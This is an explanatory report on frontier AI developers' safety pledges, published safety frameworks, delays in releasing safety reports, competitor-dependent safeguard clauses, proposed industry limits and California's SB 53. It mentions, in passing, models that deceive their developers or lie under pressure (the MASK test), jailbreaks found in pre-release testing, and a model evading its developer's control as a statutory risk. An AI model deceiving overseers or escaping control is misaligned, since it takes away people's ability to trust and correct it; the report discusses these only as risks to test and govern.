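| red-teamed its models internally | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 7 |
| used outside red-teamers | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI | 8 |
| covered all the named risks | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| reported its safety evaluations | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 5 |
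| reported the results of adversarial tests | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 5 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row. Six companies earned no points for red-teaming: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce. The seven July signatories earned 57% of the red-teaming points available to them, and the other nine companies earned 19% of theirs.

Some of the zeros reflect thin documentation more than a lack of testing. Adobe described red-teaming its image generator, Firefly, but Wang and colleagues couldn't tell which risks the tests covered, so they gave it no point. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy and fairness. It didn't get the point for covering all the named risks because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or tool use.

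The indicator on coverage is also stricter than what some companies signed, because it quotes the July list of risks without the September qualification about relevance. Adobe, for example, could arguably have kept the September promise without testing whether an image generator can self-replicate. The scoring also looks uneven in at least one place. The reason given for Anthropic's point on coverage mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but neither self-replication nor tool use. Anthropic may well have tested for both, but the published reasons alone don't make clear why it passed and Amazon didn't.

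The scores may also overstate what companies did. Companies earned points for actions they described, and nobody checked whether they had taken them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for positive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

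An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* reached similar conclusions. On the pledge's first anniversary, as Wang and colleagues recount, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Both checks relied on evidence from the companies, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if one had used inside information.

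Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from the sixth commitment, companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. For most of the pledge, that is a fair defence of their silence. A company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, for example. The defence is weaker for testing, because in the first commitment the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports. A company that released a covered model and published nothing about red-teaming broke that promise, even if it ran excellent tests.

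It is also unclear which models the pledges covered. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship, but under the July wording, a flagship less capable than the best model on the market may have carried no obligations. A company that scored zero could therefore say that it had tested the model or that it had never promised to, and outsiders would struggle to refute either claim.

### What companies promised in Seoul

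The UK and South Korean governments announced the second pledge on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of its 16 original signatories had also signed the White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI, so the pledges now covered developers in France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

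The text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is much more specific about what a company must do with a test result. Each signatory promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
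- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

Companies had to set this out in a safety framework focused on severe risks and publish it by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to follow their frameworks, to assign staff and resources to them, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking their compliance. Their pledge also lists existing best practices, which repeat most of the White House commitments, including internal and external red-teaming.

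Unlike the White House pledge, the Seoul pledge therefore connects testing with the decision to release. But the company chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". One of the definitions at the end states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not name an assessor.

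The pledge also allows companies to change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. This is sensible because the tests keep changing, but it also means that a company could raise a threshold shortly before its next model would have crossed it and still comply with the pledge's wording by explaining why.

### Who published a framework

METR's list of published policies, which it dates to 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit, includes eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR has updated the list since, so some of these names may have been added after that date. METR also doesn't say the list is complete, so other companies may have met the deadline. At least about half of the original signatories seem to have published roughly on time.

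The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, took a harsher view, reporting on 19 February that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the group grades each company on the quality of its written framework and, where there is evidence, on whether the company has followed it. These grades are one organization's judgement and can't be compared with a count of which companies published frameworks. For example, the group judged that Meta and Mistral had both fallen short, although only Meta had a framework. It also praised many of the frameworks for addressing dangers that safety researchers had warned about, such as biological weapons, hacking and models that deceive their developers.

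Four more companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, and a comparison of the original list with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the newcomers were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. This was the position for all 20 companies in December 2025:

| Published by December 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
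| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the companies in the last two rows might argue that they had nothing to write a framework about, because the pledge defines frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models and they had no such model. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves unclear why they signed.

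The December 2025 count of twelve is the latest available. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* showed the history of Anthropic's policy but gave no new total. The five leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, still had frameworks in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that all five had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. That timing suggests that by 2026 these companies were writing frameworks at least as much to satisfy regulators as to meet the Seoul pledge.

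### What the frameworks contain

A published safety framework fulfils the pledge only if it contains the main promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which elements each of the twelve frameworks contained in December 2025. Eight had conditions for halting development. Among the other four, Amazon's and xAI's had thresholds and conditions for halting a release, while Cohere's had neither.

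Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three elements. By this count, six of the 20 signatories had put the core of the Seoul pledge in writing ten months after the deadline.

Even for those six, much depends on the wording. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, so a threshold may not apply if a rival has already released a model with the same dangerous ability. One company's careless release could then lower the standard that another must meet, without any change to the second company's framework. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible, but this also makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. Among the other frameworks, xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could hardly breach it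 by not using them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the quality of the frameworks and found most of them weak. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would still score only 51%. That is almost three times the median company's score, which implies a median of about 18%. A low score on a demanding scale doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because the Seoul text does not require good practice on every point. The gap between the two scores is more telling, because each practice counted in the higher one was already in use at some competitor.

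In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute said the frameworks had "weak teeth". They sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, and a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four are among the six companies that had the full set of promises in December 2025.

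It is even harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. None of these counts or grades comes from someone who watched a company decide whether to release a model. Anyone judging from system cards must first work out which version of a framework applied, and METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and November 2026, five of them from 2026.

### Wording and monitoring compared

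| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | July: more powerful than the industry's best. September: more powerful than the company's own best | At least as capable as the most advanced models |
| When to test | For each major release; only the preamble refers to testing beforehand | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| What a bad result leads to | Disclosure in a public report | No release, if the company can't bring the risk below its own threshold |
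| Deadline | None | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Official monitor | None | None |
| Changes and expiry | Lasts until regulations cover the same issues | No end date; companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons |

The Seoul pledge was much easier to monitor because it had a deadline. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework, and the Midas Project released its verdict about a week after the summit. To assess the White House pledge, Wang and colleagues first had to turn its general language into 30 questions and then search hundreds of documents. The first version of their paper came out in August 2025, more than two years after the first companies signed. A company that had ignored the pledge would have released several models by then.

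But the Seoul pledge only made it easy to check that a document existed. Outsiders find it as hard as they did under the White House pledge to tell whether a company tests its models properly and abides by the results. No government appointed anyone to find out in either case. METR, the Midas Project and Wang's team took on the work themselves, with no right to see anything a company wanted to keep private.

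Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as compliance, fit the companies that sign them, and require regular public reporting. The White House pledge did badly on all three. It fit its signatories poorly because it asked companies that mostly don't develop models to guard their model weights, which explains some of the zero scores in the study.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

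Neither Wang and colleagues nor the Midas Project can say what companies would have done without a pledge. For some companies, the Seoul pledge mostly recorded what they were already doing. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and other developers had begun to follow.

The deadline probably did influence other companies. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three policies, and its list from just before the Paris summit includes at least eight companies. It is unlikely that so many chose those six months independently. Still, the pledge may only have brought forward documents that the companies would have written eventually, as their models became more capable and legislators began to take an interest.

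Few suitable non-signatories exist to compare with the companies that signed. Axios reports that three developers received failing grades in the July 2026 index: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek signed neither pledge, while xAI and Mistral both signed in Seoul. Three companies are too few to show that signing makes no difference, but they do show that signing doesn't reliably predict how a company will behave.

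The companies that did well on one pledge also tended to do well on the other. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum that led Wang's scores later published a framework, and five of them are among the six companies whose frameworks had all three core elements. Inflection, which scored poorly on the White House pledge, published nothing after Seoul. The two pledges are worded very differently, so the wording probably mattered less than the companies' resources and how closely critics were watching them. A pledge has little effect on a company that doesn't mind the criticism, like the indifferent firm in the five-firm illustration.

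Future pledges could provide better evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after signing, companies report what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether the pledge changed their behavior. The nearest existing example they found is a page where Anthropic lists its commitments and the actions it has taken on them. Readers can use the page to check Anthropic's own account of its compliance, but to see what the pledges changed, they would also need a record of the company's practices before it signed.

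## Which developers have tested less before release, and did their rivals follow?

Several companies that had promised to report on their tests released major models in 2025 without a safety report, or published one weeks late. In most of these cases, the company said it had tested the model, but outsiders had no results to check that claim against. There is no known case of a developer cutting its tests because a rival had done so, although some developers have rewritten their policies to allow this.

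### How general is the practice?

The latest broad comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine developers. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the subjects they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The grades are therefore matters of judgement, and Axios points out that the panel includes prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. The evidence sheets behind the grades depend less on opinion, since they list the dangers that each company reported testing for in one of its leading models.

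| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Automated AI research | Deception or loss of control | Manipulating people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
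| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), GLM 5 | No | No | No | No | No |

Companies marked "no" published no details of such a test but may still have run one. A "yes" can be based on very little evidence. xAI's entry for manipulation, for example, is based mainly on a test of whether the model goes along with a user's mistakes. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the previous model for much of the detail.

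Publishing the results of safety tests is thus a norm among the leading American developers but hardly anywhere else. On risk assessment, the reviewers gave a C+ to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, a D+ to Meta and a D- to xAI. The other four companies got an F.

Even the leaders have run fewer uplift trials, an important kind of test in which some people attempt a dangerous task (or a harmless stand-in) with an AI model and others attempt it without one. Comparing the two groups measures fairly directly what the model adds. The Future of Life Institute found no such trial for any of the nine models. Anthropic had run uplift trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had mentioned no randomized trial since the system card for GPT-5.

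This is roughly what we would expect to see if a norm were quietly weakening, but there are also innocent explanations. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed, so a new trial might have added little. Uplift trials also need many volunteers and a lot of time, so every company has a reason to drop them whatever its rivals do.

### Google and OpenAI in the spring of 2025

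Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model, without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the model almost certainly fell under the White House pledge, which required a report for each such release. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it.

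Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In the six-page document, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. According to Fortune, Google held that it owed a fuller safety report "once per model family". It published the longer report in late June.

Much of this dispute was about the word "preview". Google could say that it had not fully released the model, but the public could already use it, and a person looking for help with a weapon gains as much from a preview as from a full release. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter asking Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public gets access (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AISI and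 other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

This last claim is somewhat credible because AISI could have contradicted it. Google most likely ran the tests and reported them late. But outsiders could not have known this during the first three weeks, as Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out at the time.

That spring OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no system card and said that none was coming, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This was defensible because the White House pledge did not cover models weaker than a company's flagship. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards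 and allow misuse. In May OpenAI opened a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1 and covered topics such as jailbreaks and made-up facts, but the page did not replace a report on dangerous abilities.

The more serious allegation against OpenAI was that it now gave staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, when it had once given them months. The *Financial Times* reported this on 11 April 2025 in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, citing eight people familiar with the testing. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

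Both accounts could be true, since automated tests do save time, but automation does little to help with the open-ended probing that turned up surprises in GPT-4. This is the best-sourced case of a leading developer shortening its testing, rather than reporting it late. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. That is longer than a few days but much shorter than the months of testing GPT-4 received.

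### xAI's releases, from Grok 4 to Grok 4.5

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no safety report at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but gave no results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, also quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and a break with what other major developers did. xAI did not answer the magazine's questions. It had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments.

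xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It reports that two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, where human experts score about 22%. xAI wrote that it had responded with filters against requests for biological and chemical weapons. These were results that the public, and anyone deciding whether to worry about the model, could have used in July. The card describes the versions on sale in August, so it does not settle which safeguards were already working at launch.

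In a second case that summer, xAI seems to have run the required test, published the result and released the model regardless. The company published a new safety framework in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that broke the framework's terms, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The framework let xAI release a model only if it lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models into lying. Critics rejected the idea that a coding tool could be exempt, since the rule made no exceptions.

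xAI's reporting then became more regular. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company had evaluated the model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers weapons, hacking and manipulation. Even so, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in December 2025 that nine of the twelve published frameworks set out when or how often the company would test, and xAI's was not one of them.

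The improvement did not last. The company, by then part of SpaceX and trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter, noted the next day that there was no model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July and includes tests of biology, chemistry and hacking. The six-day delay was much shorter than six weeks, but by July 2026 a Californian statute also applied, and the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken it.

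The Grok 4.5 card also shows how a company can turn a rival's caution into a selling point. On a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known software flaws, SpaceXAI reported 80.4% for Grok 4.5, run without its usual safeguards, and 0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which refused every task. In the card's introduction, SpaceXAI promises customers that it will not restrict any legitimate use or quietly switch them to a weaker model. This example concerns safeguards more than tests, but a developer that tests, finds a danger and adds refusals will look worse in such a comparison than one that does not.

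### Developers that never adopted the practice

The four companies with no reported danger tests in the table are a different case, because they had no reported testing to cut. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed neither pledge, while Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul pledge. Z.ai said in the Future of Life Institute's survey that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before releasing GLM 5. GLM 5's technical report gives a score of 43.2% on a hacking benchmark as a measure of skill, but does not assess the risk.

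China's national rules require security assessments before launch and require providers to file their algorithms with the authorities. According to the index, however, no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier risks such as help with weapons or loss of control, and a Shanghai draft standard that lists some of them is only a recommendation. A Chinese developer may therefore have tested a model carefully for what its regulator requires but published nothing on the dangers described in American system cards.

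The gap matters more for models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's V4 and GLM 5. A company that runs its own service can add a filter when a late test finds a problem, but it can't add one to copies that other people already have. Mistral, which also releases its weights, told Axios that the index penalizes open models, and that such models let customers build in the safety controls they need and let independent researchers examine them. Independent examination is a real advantage, but it starts after release, when a dangerous model would already be available.

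These developers are also getting closer to the leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, a newsletter from July 2026, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had narrowed the gap with the best American models without generally matching them. A company that doesn't follow the norm puts little pressure on those that do while its product is much worse, but that pressure grows as the gap narrows.

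### What governments see before release

Voluntary testing by government institutes could partly make up for a missing report, because someone outside the company would know the results. Most leading American developers have agreements with CAISI, the US institute, though NIST did not name Meta when it announced the newest agreements in May 2026.

An agreement does not show which models the institutes tested, or for what. The evidence in the Future of Life Institute's index is more specific:

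| Model | Government testing reported | Private testers named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI: hacking and misaligned behaviour | None |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI: hacking. CAISI: hacking and biology | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None named | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Muse Spark | None named | Eight organizations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio |
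| Grok 4.1 | None named | None |

AISI worked with pre-release versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and could read the model's full written reasoning. Google's entry may understate what happened, since the company has also kept quiet about government testing that it later confirmed. The index found no public mention of outside testing before release at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

Such tests can find problems the developer missed. The Center for AI Safety reported that, while testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release, AISI found jailbreaks within hours that worked on all kinds of hacking requests. OpenAI said it fixed the problem before the public launch on 9 July 2026, though AISI had no power to require a fix.

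The public learns only part of this. OpenAI told the institute that outside evaluators need the company's approval to publish pre-launch results, that it has the final say over what its system cards include, and that some government findings stay internal. Google DeepMind also writes its own summary of what testers found. There are sensible reasons to withhold details, since a full account of a jailbreak would help people use it. But a government institute's access reassures outsiders only as far as they trust the institute to speak up, and the institute depends on the company for future access.

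The American arrangements have also become less clearly voluntary. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners because the government had asked it to stagger the release. A June 2026 federal order addresses similar issues.

### Permission to follow a rival

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to do less if their competitors do. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser, saying that adopting its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field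 adopt similar protocols".

OpenAI added a similar provision to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

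The companies argue that one firm's restraint achieves little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that in such a case it would add little to the risk itself. Google said that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. The argument has some merit, because if a rival's unprotected model will already explain how to make a pathogen, a refusal from OpenAI mostly sends the person asking to the rival.

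But the conditions in OpenAI's clause are weaker than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because the rival's release has already raised that risk and OpenAI's change would add little by comparison. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

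By mid-2026 the leading developers had gone further and weakened their commitments to pause. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic had replaced its commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's index describes such conditional promises as an incentive for a collective race to the bottom.

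No company is known to have invoked one of these clauses. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, so the absence of one is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI has not invoked it. Google's sentence contained no such requirement, so outsiders might never learn that the company had relied on it. A company can also avoid invoking a clause by rewriting the framework, as Anthropic did.

### Did one lapse lead to another?

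The norm of publishing cards appeared to weaken during 2025, though none of the companies involved cited a rival's lapse as its reason. OpenAI was late with its Deep Research card in February, Google's card was missing in March, Meta published a thin one for Llama 4 in April, OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 the same month, and xAI published nothing for Grok 4 in July.

A shared cause would produce the same sequence. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that standards were falling across the industry. The Trump administration had also revoked President Biden's order on AI, and Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that policies for growth should come before safety. Each company could have responded to these pressures without looking at what the others published. The *Financial Times*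 likewise attributed OpenAI's shorter tests to competition rather than to a rival having tested less.

Grok 4 was the most complete lapse of the year by a leading American developer, but the others did not copy it. This counts against the simple theory that one developer's lapse leads its rivals to do the same. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published danger tests for their main models in 2026. Meta moved in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. After the criticism of Llama 4, it produced a report of at least 70 pages on Muse Spark, with outside testers and a finding that the model would be high-risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards.

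In the five-firm illustration, a single indifferent company was enough to make all the others test less. That did not happen in 2025, most likely because reputation still mattered to the other companies and xAI won few of their customers by releasing Grok 4 without a report. The law may also have helped. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, less than three months after Grok 4 came out, so the norm had little time to fail without it.

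The best evidence that rivals' conduct matters is that some companies rewrote their frameworks to make their promises explicitly depend on what competitors do. This shows that developers expect to lower their standards if rivals do, but not that any of them has shortened a test for that reason. Proving that would take something like a dated internal message in which a manager cuts a testing period because a rival skipped one, and outsiders rarely see such messages. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that it has never happened.

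### Could the companies agree on limits?

Developers who fear that their rivals will test less could promise one another not to. In 2026 several leading developers moved towards such an agreement, at least in public. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted how many conditions they had attached to these statements. A pause would need several well-funded companies, in the United States, China and elsewhere, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and nobody had defined what would start or end a pause.

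On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the company leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, and customers who pay for better models could argue that a joint delay is such an agreement. They must show that the companies agreed, though, and similar public statements by several executives may not be enough. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that a suit could not go ahead on parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. A firmer joint safety promise reassures each company more about the others, but it also looks more like the agreement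 that the law forbids.

How far developers' agreements can go under antitrust law probably depends on what they cover. An agreement to use the same test for biological risk resembles the technical standards that many industries share, while an agreement not to release models above some level of ability restricts what customers can buy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

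OpenAI made the most concrete proposal on 30 November 2026. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that each developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would move over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words it is

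perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that a company can compute without agreeing with anyone on which abilities are dangerous.

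Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

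Kaplan objects to the proposed measure, and a better one might meet those objections, but two harder problems would remain. A limit of this kind binds only the companies that accept it, and the absence of Chinese developers and SpaceXAI would matter most. There is also the antitrust risk, since the proposal asks competitors to agree on how good their products may be. A statute largely avoids the antitrust risk because companies can each obey the same law without making an agreement with one another.

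## What does California's SB 53 require before a release?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its own rules for managing catastrophic risk and to follow them. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also report what it did. The law doesn't name a test that every model must undergo, require an outside tester, or forbid the release of a model that does badly. The amount of testing it requires therefore depends mostly on each company's published rules.

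Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) still described its obligations as in effect on 9 July 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 to the state's Business and Professions Code and a chapter on whistleblowers to its Labor Code.

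### Which companies, models and dangers

Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, which is below the threshold, and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved model falls under the law.

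A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. That figure includes the revenue of all companies under common control, so a laboratory inside a big group may count as large even if its own sales are small. Investment isn't revenue, so a new company that has raised billions but sold little is not large. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules, but the civil penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large ones.

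Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
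- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers fewer risks than the leading developers test for. It doesn't cover bias or political manipulation. A model that helps a criminal plan a hack doesn't clearly qualify either, because the definition includes only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The definition also excludes information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A company therefore can't use the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot already gives out the same instructions. Meta's "uniquely enable" test, by contrast, may let Meta justify a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's. The statute only limits this excuse, though, because companies still choose their own danger thresholds.

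### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the statute's term for a safety framework on catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous abilities;
3. applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments;
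4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to serious incidents;
9. making sure that staff carry all this out;
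10. managing catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" each subject on a list, so the company must cover every subject but decides what to promise on each. It must review the framework at least once a year.

### The transparency report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

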